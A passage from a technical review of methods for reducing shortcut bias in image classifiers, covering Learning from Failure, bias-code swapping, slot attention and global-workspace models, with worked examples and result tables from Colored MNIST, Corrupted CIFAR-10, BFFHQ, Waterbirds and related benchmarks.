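Neither property requires the two codes to be statistically independent. In Colored MNIST, even perfect codes for digit and colour are strongly correlated, because almost every 7 is blue. Disentanglement concerns how the codes change when only one attribute changes, and biased data contains few examples of such changes.

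### Why the data alone cannot separate the attributes

Locatello and colleagues prove that disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data, if the learner sees only unlabelled inputs. Suppose that independent hidden factors $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$, with $d>1$, generate the images. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

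$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every new factor therefore depends on every old one. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, so are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. Either pair could have generated the same images, and a code that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. The theorem also covers distributions that change under rotation, such as uniform ones.

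The team also trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify good models without labels for the true factors.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to biased classification, since it assumes independent factors and no labels. But labels alone aren't enough to separate digit from colour when both predict the label. Debiasing methods supply the missing assumption, usually that a network learns the bias attribute more easily than the intrinsic one. They also need some conflicting images, where the two attributes point to different labels.

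### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues based *Learning from Failure* on how the loss changes during training. On Colored MNIST, the loss on aligned images quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first, then began to fall. When colour was the label and the digit was the bias attribute, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

The method trains two networks at the same time:

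1. A helper network trains with a loss that strengthens its early preferences, so it comes to rely on the bias attribute.
2. For each image, the method compares the helper's loss with the main network's loss and computes a weight.
3. The main network trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE) multiplied by that weight. It is the one that makes the final predictions.

The helper's loss is *generalised cross-entropy* (GCE), which comes from Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's label, then

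$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{GCE}=p^q\,\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Nam and colleagues use $q=0.7$, so an image with $p=0.99$ keeps 99% of its cross-entropy gradient, one with $p=0.1$ keeps 20%, and one with $p=0.001$ keeps less than 1%. Once the helper confidently mistakes a green 7 for another digit, that image therefore has almost no further influence on the helper's training.

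The helper learns most from images it is starting to get right, rather than those it already classifies well. The ordinary gradient at the output for the correct class is proportional to $1-p$, which is tiny for well-classified images. Weighting this gradient by $p^{0.7}$ makes it proportional to $p^{0.7}(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is about 0.41.

The weight is the *relative difficulty* of the image,

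$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{helper}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{helper}}+\mathrm{CE}_{\text{main}}}.$$

The losses below are made up to show how it behaves.

| Training image | Helper's loss | Main network's loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Aligned, with a more confident helper | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Conflicting | 4 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Conflicting, but memorised by the helper | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

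If 0.5% of the images are conflicting, weights of 0.09 for aligned images and 0.83 for conflicting ones raise the conflicting images' share of the total weight to only about 4%. With the more confident helper, their share is about two thirds. But if the helper memorises the conflicting images, their weight drops to about that of the aligned ones and the method stops working.

An ablation by Nam and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained the helper on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, using ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE. The main network then scored 49.90% on the unbiased test set, no better than the 50.34% of a network trained by ERM. With GCE, it scored 74.01%.

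With 0.5% conflicting images, the method raised accuracy from 35.34% to 63.39% on Colored MNIST and from 17.93% to 31.66% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Group DRO, which uses labels for the bias attribute to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group, scored 59.67% and 29.26%. On CelebA's hair-colour task, accuracy on conflicting photographs rose from 52.52% to 81.24%, close to Group DRO's 83.40%.

The main network's remaining errors had different causes on the two artificial datasets. On Colored MNIST, it scored 63.49% on the conflicting images, almost the same as on the whole unbiased set, so it no longer favoured images with the expected colour. It still misread more than a third of the digits. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored 28.61% on the conflicting images, which implies about 59% on the aligned ones, so it still relied heavily on the corruption.

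### Swapping bias codes between images

Lee and colleagues think reweighting falls short because a network can memorise the few conflicting images in its training set. They tested this by separately varying the number of distinct conflicting images and how often such images appeared during training. For Colored MNIST, the larger pool had 2,449 conflicting images and the smaller had 491. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased test sets.

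| Conflicting images available | Share of each training batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool from the 5% dataset | 50% | 83.77% | 46.99% |
| Pool from the 5% dataset | 1% | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| Pool from the 1% dataset | 50% | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| Pool from the 1% dataset | 1% | 49.91% | 23.98% |

Seeing varied images rarely worked better than seeing the same few images often. The aligned images already contain thousands of different handwritten shapes, but nearly always in the expected colour. Lee and colleagues' method, disentangled feature augmentation (LFA), aims to combine those shapes with other colours inside the network:

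1. Two encoders turn each image into an intrinsic code $z_i$ and a bias code $z_b$.
2. Two linear classifiers, $C_i$ and $C_b$, each receive both codes joined together, $z=[z_i;z_b]$. $C_b$ trains with GCE, and $C_i$ trains with cross-entropy weighted by relative difficulty, as in *Learning from Failure*.
3. The loss of $C_i$ changes only the intrinsic encoder, and the loss of $C_b$ changes only the bias encoder. Blocking the other gradients is meant to keep each encoder from learning the other's attribute.
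4. After 10,000 training steps, the method also shuffles the bias codes among the images in each batch, which gives $z_{\text{swap}}=[z_i;\tilde z_b]$.

For a swapped pair, $C_i$ has to predict the label $y$ of the image that supplied the intrinsic code, and $C_b$ has to predict the label $\tilde y$ of the image that supplied the bias code:

$$L_{\text{swap}}=W(z)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C_i(z_{\text{swap}}),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{GCE}\big(C_b(z_{\text{swap}}),\tilde y\big),$$

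where $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the second term. With ten equally common colours, about 90% of the swapped pairs combine a digit with an unexpected colour, compared with 0.5% of the images in the hardest dataset. With two equally common classes, as in a balanced version of BFFHQ, the figure would be about half.

Swapping has to be delayed because the codes are mixed at first. The intrinsic code of a blue 7 may still contain blue, and the bias code from another image may still contain traces of that image's digit. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the delay with 1% conflicting images in the first two datasets and 0.5% in BFFHQ.

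| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.09% | 25.82% | 56.87% |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.03% | 27.73% | 59.40% |
| Swapping from the start | 72.29% | 32.81% | 61.27% |
| Swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.73% | 52.31% | 63.87% |

The delayed version did best on all three. Lee and colleagues write that swapping from the start makes performance worse, but performance fell only on Colored MNIST, where the difference is within the variation between runs. The 52.31% for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is also doubtful, since their main results give 36.49% for the same share of conflicting images.

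In those main results, LFA scored 65.22% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, compared with 52.50% for *Learning from Failure*. The gap was much smaller on Corrupted CIFAR-10 (29.95% and 28.57%) and BFFHQ (63.87% and 62.2%). With 5% conflicting images in Colored MNIST, *Learning from Failure* scored 80.57%, slightly below ERM's 82.17%. However, Nam and colleagues had measured a clear improvement on their own version of the dataset.

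The reasoning behind the two methods comes down to three premises:

1. The network learns the bias attribute before the intrinsic one.
2. A high loss in the biased network therefore marks a conflicting sample.
3. Swapped codes act as new conflicting samples.

*Learning from Failure* needs only the first two. Each of them holds under some conditions and fails under others.

### Does the network learn the bias first?

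Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a sufficient condition for very wide networks and two classes. If $\alpha$ is the share of aligned samples, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, the condition is

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c.$$

When the condition holds, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on aligned samples and above it on conflicting ones. An even guess between two classes gives a loss of $\log 2$. To meet the condition, the spurious feature has to be only about 1% stronger than the core feature when 99.5% of samples are aligned, but more than twice as strong when 75% are. The theory doesn't include a way to measure these strengths in a real photograph, so one can't check the condition in advance.

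The premise that simple features are spurious is wrong when the intrinsic attribute is the easier one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Let Samples Speak* that it fails when the task changes from naming digits to naming colours. Often this does no damage, because ERM already recognises colours almost perfectly, but when labels are noisy, the debiasing step may discard useful information. In the two-colour example where colour was the invariant attribute, *Learning from Failure* did worse than ERM.

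Li and colleagues propose a different test, based on where samples lie among the network's features. They compute the average position of each class, its centroid, and look for samples closer to another class's centroid than to their own. In their theoretical model, the core feature has size 1, the spurious feature has size $B$, and the two agree in a share $\rho$ of the samples. The conflicting samples are exactly those nearer the wrong centroid if

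$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

If the spurious feature is weaker than this, no sample in the model crosses over and the method makes no correction. It would therefore not change a classifier meant to recognise colour, whereas a method that always treats colour as spurious would harm it. However, the method depends on a strong spurious feature, and a mislabelled sample would also lie near the wrong centroid.

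Newer methods still rely on what a network learns early in training. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a helper model on CelebA for one epoch (one pass through the data) and uses its predictions in place of bias labels. It then searches an ordinary trained network for a smaller network within it that relies less on the bias. The results were competitive with those of *Learning from Failure*.

### Do high losses identify conflicting samples?

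An image can have a high loss under the helper because its bias attribute is unusual, its intrinsic attribute is hard to recognise, or its label is wrong. Zhang and Sabuncu designed the GCE loss for the last case, to make a network give less weight to images that disagreed with their labels, since those labels might be wrong. *Learning from Failure* uses the same loss to find such images and then gives them more weight.

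Suppose someone has labelled a blue 7 as a 3. The helper classifies by colour, predicts 7 and has a loss of, say, 4. If the main network recognises the shape correctly, its loss is also about 4, so the image gets a weight of 0.5. The conflicting image in the earlier example got 0.83, so the method gives some protection against wrong labels. But if the main network starts to memorise the wrong label and its loss falls to 0.2, the weight rises to 0.95. In BFFHQ, an error rate of 1% would mean 192 wrong labels, twice the number of conflicting photographs.

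This concern is realistic because standard benchmarks contain wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that Waterbirds has mislabelled examples and that the two-colour Colored MNIST includes them by design. It also introduces a harder test in which up to 60% of minority-group labels are wrong, so the samples a debiasing method needs most are also the least reliable.

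The premise has some support under less extreme conditions. *NeuronTune* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that more than half of the misclassified samples in a class are conflicting if over three quarters of the class is aligned, the core signal is much noisier than the spurious one, and the model's predictions otherwise contain little noise. Nearly half of the misclassified samples could still be aligned.

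In an experiment on Waterbirds, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged samples whose classification was fragile after training, a different signal from early loss. This method caught about 70% of the conflicting samples and flagged only 6% of the aligned ones, but aligned samples were so much more common that they made up 293 of the 462 flagged. At the same detection rates, in a dataset with 0.5% conflicting samples, only about one flagged sample in twenty would be conflicting.

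Finding conflicting samples may not be enough either. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang et al., 2025) used a network's errors to score each training sample's difficulty, then trained new classifiers on the hardest or easiest 40%. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
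| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

On Waterbirds, the hardest samples were the most useful, as the premise predicts, but the result was the opposite on CelebA. When Dharmasiri and colleagues built small training sets with equal numbers from each group, choosing the hardest samples within each group gave similar or worse worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. Hard samples can therefore be poor training data even when the groups are balanced. These experiments selected data instead of reweighting it, so they test sample difficulty, the signal behind *Learning from Failure*, more than the method itself.

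Fazla and Hashemi attribute the problem to measuring an example's difficulty with a single score, which can rate a common bird on an unusual background as harder than an unusual bird on a common background. They first train a network to rely on the spurious feature, then train a second one with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its outputs, so the second gains little by repeating what the first already predicts correctly. This gives separate scores for the difficulty of the bird and of the background. Training an ordinary classifier on the 10% of Waterbirds that they selected this way improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

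Another option is to study the images that a biased classifier labels most confidently. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) looks for the concepts these images share. They far outnumber the bias-conflicting images, so a few wrong labels should have less effect on an average over them. The method still assumes that the classifier's confidence comes mainly from the bias attribute. If it comes from the intrinsic attribute, the method will identify that attribute as the bias.

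### When there are few or no conflicting samples

Swapping codes is meant to make up for a shortage of conflicting samples, but the network needs some of those samples to learn to separate the codes. If every 7 is blue and no other digit is, the helper can reach a low loss on every image, and the weights carry no information about colour. Swapping the codes would then be pointless, because nothing in training would have determined which code should hold the shape.

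*BiasEdit* (2026) tested methods on training data with no conflicting samples. Existing methods did very well on aligned test images, but their accuracy on conflicting ones was often below random guessing. The paper's method detects the attributes and edits the images to create the missing combinations, which raised accuracy on conflicting images significantly. As the underspecification argument implies, the knowledge needed for those edits has to come from outside the biased training set.

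### Do swapped codes act like new images?

The ablation is the best evidence that the two encoders learn separate representations of intrinsic and bias attributes. On Colored MNIST, adding delayed swapping raised their accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to turn the codes back into pictures. Changing the bias code changed a digit's colour while mostly preserving its shape, so the codes were at least partly compositional.

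They also checked whether each classifier kept its accuracy when the bias code was swapped for one from a different image. On Colored MNIST, digit accuracy fell from 76.08% to 71.40%, so the digit classifier still used the bias code to some extent. On BFFHQ, neither classifier's accuracy fell. But the bias classifier identified gender only 49.00% of the time before the swap and 51.60% after, about the same as guessing between two options, so this result isn't evidence of separation.

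Stable accuracy would show only that the intrinsic classifier ignores the bias code. The *intrinsic* code could still contain colour. If the intrinsic code of a blue 7 contains blue, swapping the bias code doesn't remove it, and the classifier can use it to predict 7. The swap loss doesn't penalise this. Only the extra weight on real conflicting images discourages it, so LFA still depends on the small group of images it is meant to supplement.

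*Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion* (2026) applies feature swapping to robot perception, on the grounds that a domain feature from another image has no natural correlation with the current one. This holds for the swapped pair, but the intrinsic feature may still contain information about its own domain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete disentanglement remains difficult, especially for attributes as closely related as age and gender in photographs.

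### Several biases at once

*Learning from Failure* and LFA each have one biased branch, but real images can contain several shortcuts. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) argue in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* that methods without bias labels typically assume at most one dominant bias.

Suppose digits have a coloured foreground and a coloured background, each of which independently matches the label 99% of the time. If the helper relies on the background, its loss is high on the 1% of images where the background conflicts with the label. But the foreground still matches the label in 99% of those images, so giving them more weight teaches the main network to use the foreground colour. Both colours conflict with the label in only 0.01% of images, or about 6 out of 60,000. The helper is also unlikely to learn the foreground colour once the background predicts most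 labels, as in gradient starvation.

Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another, which researchers call the Whac-A-Mole problem. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a 2023 study that documented this problem on UrbanCars and variants of ImageNet. It also cites work on regression in which removing a spurious feature lowered accuracy and affected some groups more than others.

Dwivedi and colleagues train a separate encoder for each known bias, then penalise the main network when its loss is sensitive to the directions those encoders found. On digits with two colour biases at 99%, their method scored 74.6% on unbiased data, compared with 25.5% for ERM. It needs labels for every bias attribute during training, and it did not separate gender from make-up well on CelebA, where the two are strongly correlated.

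### Working without bias labels

Many methods that don't need bias labels for training still use them to choose settings. *Peel, Don't Whack* lists several, including Just Train Twice (JTT), which is similar to *Learning from Failure* but trains its two models one after the other. Lee and colleagues use different loss weights for different datasets, and for Corrupted CIFAR-10 even for different shares of conflicting images. Someone who doesn't know the bias would find it hard to choose these weights, since models that use the shortcut score well on a validation set with the same correlation. Locatello and colleagues had the same difficulty picking out well-disentangled models.

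*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) corrects a trained network as it makes predictions, without bias labels or retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. JTT, which uses bias labels only for validation, reached 86.7% and 81.1%. A method that retrains just the last layer on data with bias labels reached 92.9% and 88.3%. The Waterbirds networks differed in size, but the gap is large on both datasets.

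The difficulty remains when starting from a pretrained network. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared debiasing methods on UrbanCars, using features from a frozen CLIP model. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a linear classifier trained on the same features without debiasing.

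## Attention as a bottleneck

Lee and colleagues use two encoders and blocked gradients to keep the intrinsic and bias codes apart. Another approach is to pass a network's features through a small set of vectors called *slots*, in the hope that each slot will learn to represent one thing. The architecture then limits the information that passes through, so the loss needs no information penalty.

Slots collect information through *attention*, a way of looking things up by content. An image encoder typically produces a list of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. Attention turns each vector into a *key*, used for matching, and a *value*, the content to pass on. A *query* is a vector of the same length as the keys. The network takes the dot product of the query with each key, uses the softmax function to convert these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the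 weighted average of the values. Learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values, so training determines what counts as a match.

### Slot attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, designed a form of attention that represents a scene as a set of objects. It works as follows:

1. Draw the starting slots at random from a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and spread.
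2. Compute a query from each slot, and a key and a value $v_i$ from each feature. The score $M_{ij}$ of feature $i$ with slot $j$ is the dot product of key and query, divided by $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is their length.
3. Turn each feature's scores into shares across the slots, $a_{ij}=e^{M_{ij}}/\sum_l e^{M_{il}}$.
4. Give each slot the weighted average of the values it attracted, $u_j=\sum_i a_{ij}v_i\,/\sum_i a_{ij}$.
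5. Compute the new slot from the old slot and $u_j$ with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep.
6. Go back to step 2. Locatello and colleagues trained with three rounds.

In step 3, the softmax runs over the slots, so a slot can gain a larger share of a feature only if other slots lose some of theirs. This is why researchers say that slots compete. Each feature's shares sum to one, so every part of the input goes to at least one slot. In ordinary attention, the softmax runs over the features instead, so several queries can all attend to the same feature and leave the rest out.

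A small example has three features, (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3), and two slots, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The vectors serve directly as keys, queries and values, without scaling or normalisation, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Feature | Score with A | Score with B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

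Slot A's shares add up to 1.73, so its update is

$$u_A=\frac{0.95\,(3,0)+0.73\,(2,1)+0.05\,(0,3)}{1.73}\approx(2.50,\ 0.50),$$

and slot B's is about (0.54, 2.46). If the GRU simply replaced each slot with its update, A's share of the middle feature would rise from 73% to 88% in the next round. Repeating the loop therefore sharpens the division, much as the k-means algorithm does when it alternates between assigning points to clusters and recomputing the cluster centres.

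In the main experiments, a decoder had to rebuild the image from the slots. On rendered scenes with up to six simple objects, the resulting division of the image scored 98.8% for agreement with the true objects, where 0% is a random division and 100% a perfect one. Replacing slot attention with ordinary network layers lowered the score to 60.4%. Slot attention scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of the scenes, so it did not need colour to tell these objects apart.

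What the slots represent depends on the training objective. Locatello and colleagues describe the slots' specialisation as "implicit and fully driven by the downstream task". On biased data, slots may therefore learn to represent the bias attribute, because using that attribute helps with the task.

### The shared global workspace

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) uses a small memory to pass information between the parts of a network. According to *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), Global Workspace Theory holds that specialised modules in the brain share information through a common space of fixed capacity, which selects what a person consciously experiences. Goyal and colleagues borrow the theory's limited, shared memory but not its claim about consciousness.

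In a transformer, a type of network built around attention, each position in the input (such as a patch of an image) counts as a module. Normally every module exchanges information with every other one. With a workspace, the exchange has two steps:

1. **Writing.** Each memory slot sends out a query, and the modules supply the keys and values. The softmax runs over the modules, so they compete for space in each memory slot. One version admits only a fixed number of the highest-scoring modules.
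2. **Broadcasting.** Each module sends a query to the updated memory and adds the answer to its own state.

In slot attention, slots compete for each feature, so every feature is assigned to some slot. When modules instead compete for each memory slot, a module that scores poorly with every slot contributes almost nothing.

Goyal and colleagues expected limited capacity to make a network concentrate on what matters for its task. Their clearest evidence comes from predicting the paths of bouncing balls. They varied the number of memory slots and measured the network's prediction error and how well it told the balls apart (a score of 1 is perfect).

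| Memory slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Both too little and too much capacity hurt performance here. The benefit was much smaller for tracking a hidden object in a video, where accuracy rose from 70.83% to at most 71.33%, a difference within the reported variation between runs. None of these experiments tested for shortcuts.

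### Concept-Centric Transformers

Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, combine the two ideas to make image classifiers easier to interpret. Their module replaces the last layer of an existing network. Slot attention first summarises the image's features in a set of "concept slots". The features then query the slots, and the network computes its class scores from the result. For an image $x$, the scores are

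$$\sum_{c}\gamma_c(x)\,\beta_c(x),$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the average attention weight on slot $c$ and $\beta_c$ is the list of class scores that the slot's content supports. A user can therefore see how much each slot contributed to the answer.

The training loss is cross-entropy plus two optional penalties. One pulls the attention weights towards a pattern an expert has supplied, such as which parts of a bird matter for its species. The other lowers the entropy of the attention weights, so that each feature depends on only a few slots.

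On 200 classes of ImageNet, without expert patterns, the best version scored 83.7%, compared with 83.3% for ViT-S, the small vision transformer it was built on. The version with the original slot attention scored only 76.3%. Hong, Park and Pavlic attribute problems of this kind partly to the random starting slots, and the better versions use later variants of the method. Slots made the network easier to inspect with little or no loss of accuracy, but they did not make it much more accurate.

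Hong and colleagues later ran the shape tests in the paper that introduced the Debiasing Global Workspace. They trained a Concept-Centric Transformer on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared it with six convolutional networks on the altered images of Geirhos and colleagues. The transformer had the highest accuracy on black silhouettes and competitive accuracy on edge drawings and on images repainted in artistic styles. On cue-conflict images, whose shape and texture match different categories, it classified by shape more often than the other networks. It has 24 million parameters, compared with 127 million for the largest network in the comparison.

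Hong and colleagues took this as a reason to use slots for debiasing. They hypothesised that reliance on a bias attribute is a form of texture bias, so a network that learns shapes should also resist misleading colours or corruptions. Nobody would have to name the bias in advance or prepare special training images.

This argument holds only if the slots caused the preference for shape, which the comparison does not establish. The slot model was built on a vision transformer, while all the other networks were convolutional, so the difference could come from the transformer. A plain ViT-S would have been the obvious control. The slots were also a weak bottleneck, at least in the number of vectors, since the model had 150 of them and its backbone divides an image into 196 patches.

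It also depends on the preference surviving training on biased data. The tested network was trained on ImageNet, where object shape is useful, and with cross-entropy alone, since both optional penalties had a weight of zero. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, also list oversensitivity to low-level features and a limited ability to capture contours and shapes among the weaknesses of existing slot methods. They study unsupervised object discovery, so their criticism may not apply to a classifier with a strong backbone, but it weakens the case that attention to shape is a built-in property of slots.

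Finally, shape has to be the intrinsic attribute. This is true of handwritten digits and mostly true of the objects in CIFAR-10, but doubtful for the faces in BFFHQ, where the label is age and the bias attribute is gender. Wrinkles are texture, and men's and women's faces differ in shape, so a preference for shape could strengthen the bias.

### Do slots limit information?

Hong and colleagues call their design an "information bottleneck" in their paper's title. Strictly, an information bottleneck limits the mutual information between the input and the representation. Using a small number of slots does not do this by itself, because slots contain real numbers, and a single real number can have any number of digits.

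A layer can reduce its input to a single dimension without losing any information. A greyscale MNIST digit, for example, has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Writing each brightness as three digits and joining them in order gives one 2,352-digit number that contains the whole image.

Computers round numbers, which limits how much information the slots can hold, but the limit is very loose. Two slots of eight numbers each, stored in the usual 32 bits per number, can hold 512 bits. That is about 150 times the 3.38 bits needed to record both the digit and its colour perfectly in the earlier Colored MNIST calculation. Even giving each of the 55,000 training images its own code would take less than 16 bits, half the size of one stored number.

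Noise would give a tighter bound. If each number varied with a standard deviation of 1 and the network added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, each number could carry at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1^2}{0.1^2}\right)\approx 3.33$$

bits, and sixteen of them at most 53. The variational information bottleneck adds noise of this kind and also charges the network for the information that gets through. Slot attention has some randomness in its starting slots, but training can produce final slots that barely depend on it.

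The loss does not measure how much information the slots hold either. The entropy penalty in Concept-Centric Transformers applies to the attention weights, not to the content of the slots. It is lowest when each feature puts all its weight on one slot, but that slot can contain any amount of detail. When the slots are trained to reconstruct an image, as in the original experiments, the loss even encourages them to keep information about the input. *QASA* (2026) calls slot attention a "set-structured bottleneck", and in that literature "bottleneck" describes the architecture, not a measured limit on bits.

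Slots still force some selection in practice, through limited capacity and competition. Trained networks don't pack an image into the digits of one number, because later layers would have great difficulty unpacking it. In the worked example, six numbers went in and four came out, so many different sets of features would give the same slots. The bouncing-ball results also show that the size of a memory can change what a network learns.

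But this selection could well keep the colour in Colored MNIST, and averaging might even favour it. Every inked patch of a blue 7 is blue, so any weighted average of those patches will be blue. The average preserves the arrangement of the strokes only if the features also record the patches' positions. This is a conjecture, and the effect would matter less if each feature already summarised the whole digit.

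### Separating objects from backgrounds

Slots are more likely to help when the spurious cue is in a different part of the image from the object. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much separating the two helps, and whether it requires slots.

Rubinstein and colleagues first compared slot methods with segmentation models, which outline the objects in a picture. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method scored 29.9 out of 100 for how well its masks fitted the objects. Two segmentation models, HQES and Segment Anything, scored 63.8 and 69.7 without training on such scenes. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since HQES learned from images with outlines marked, while slot methods have to discover objects without them. The researchers reply that there is no good reason to avoid such data when it exists.

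To classify an image with the masks, they replaced everything outside each mask with grey, cropped the image and gave the result to a CLIP model. They took the final answer from the mask most likely to show the main object, and chose this mask in two ways. One method picked the mask for which the classifier gave the correct label the highest probability. The other, which needed no label, picked the mask for which the average certainty of several classifiers was highest.

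The table shows worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and ordinary accuracy for ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-D. ImageNet-9 puts objects on backgrounds from other classes, and ImageNet-D consists of generated images with varied backgrounds. The slot masks come from FT-Dinosaur, and the segmentation masks come from HQES.

| Masks and choice of mask | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
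|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| Slot masks, without label | 83.8% | 95.2% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| Slot masks, with label | 92.1% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| Segmentation masks, without label | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| Segmentation masks, with label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

The results that use the label are upper limits, because the classifier gets one chance per mask to be right. Rubinstein and colleagues present them as a test of the masks, not as a practical method. Without the label, segmentation masks still helped on three of the four tests, but on ImageNet-9 the results were worse than without masks. Outlining objects is now fairly easy, and the remaining difficulty is choosing the object that the label refers to, which a mask does not indicate.

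Removing the background can also show how much of a classifier's failure the background caused. On CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs, CLIP was 15.0 percentage points less accurate on animals against unusual backgrounds than on those against typical ones. With the background greyed out, the gap was still 8.5 points, even when the mask isolating the animal was chosen using the photograph's label. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that many of the photographs with unusual backgrounds are harder to classify for reasons other than the background.

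Slot methods have also had some success against shortcuts. CoBalT, which groups slots into concepts, reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.0% on UrbanCars with a ResNet-50, according to results that Rubinstein and colleagues collected. With the same type of network, *Learning from Failure* reached 34.0% and Just Train Twice reached 55.8%. UrbanCars suits slot methods because its misleading cues occupy their own parts of the image.

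### Slots and workspaces in 2026

More recent work has improved how slots divide images. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler et al., 2026) applies slot attention to several layers of a pretrained vision transformer instead of only the last one, then merges the slots that cover the same object. Adding this to an existing method gave the best results so far for unsupervised segmentation on two datasets of real photographs and one of synthetic scenes. The evaluation measures how well masks overlap with objects, so a slot that mixes a dog's shape with its colour counts as correct if its mask matches the dog.

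*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) uses slots to recognise images unlike the training data. Each slot makes its own class prediction, and the method treats combinations that never occurred in training differently from familiar ones. For a picture of a dog and a shark in the ocean, an ordinary classifier was 52.9% confident of its answer, while the slot-based one was 20.8% confident. This is useful for detecting unusual inputs, but the method relies on the correlations that debiasing tries to overcome. Dai and colleagues explain that training reinforces pairs such as dog and grass and suppresses pairs such as dog and ocean. The method might therefore mistake an ordinary picture of a dog on a beach for an unusual input.

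A workspace can learn to ignore unreliable inputs if it is trained to identify them. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) built a workspace that combines images, text and lists of attributes, froze it, and trained an attention mechanism to weight the three sources, with noise added to two of them. The mechanism had only 4,544 parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two rival systems, and was more robust than either at most noise levels it had not been trained on. It also transferred to new tasks without retraining.

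That kind of selection is easier than debiasing for two reasons. The sources are separate inputs with their own encoders, so the network doesn't have to disentangle them. Noise also makes a source less useful for predicting the label, so training with the ordinary loss makes the mechanism rely on it less. A bias attribute, by contrast, appears in the same image as the intrinsic attribute and helps predict the label throughout training.

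### Regions are not attributes

Slot attention on image patches divides an image by region because it splits each patch's attention weight among the slots. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a slot that captures a blue 7 captures both its shape and its colour. Even a perfect mask around the digit would not remove the colour.

Slots are meant to keep an object's attributes together. Locatello and colleagues also trained a version in which each slot had to predict the position, shape, material, colour and size of one object. It did this well, so a single slot contained all five attributes. This is useful for describing a scene because it records which colour belongs to which shape, but debiasing would require colour and shape to be in different slots.

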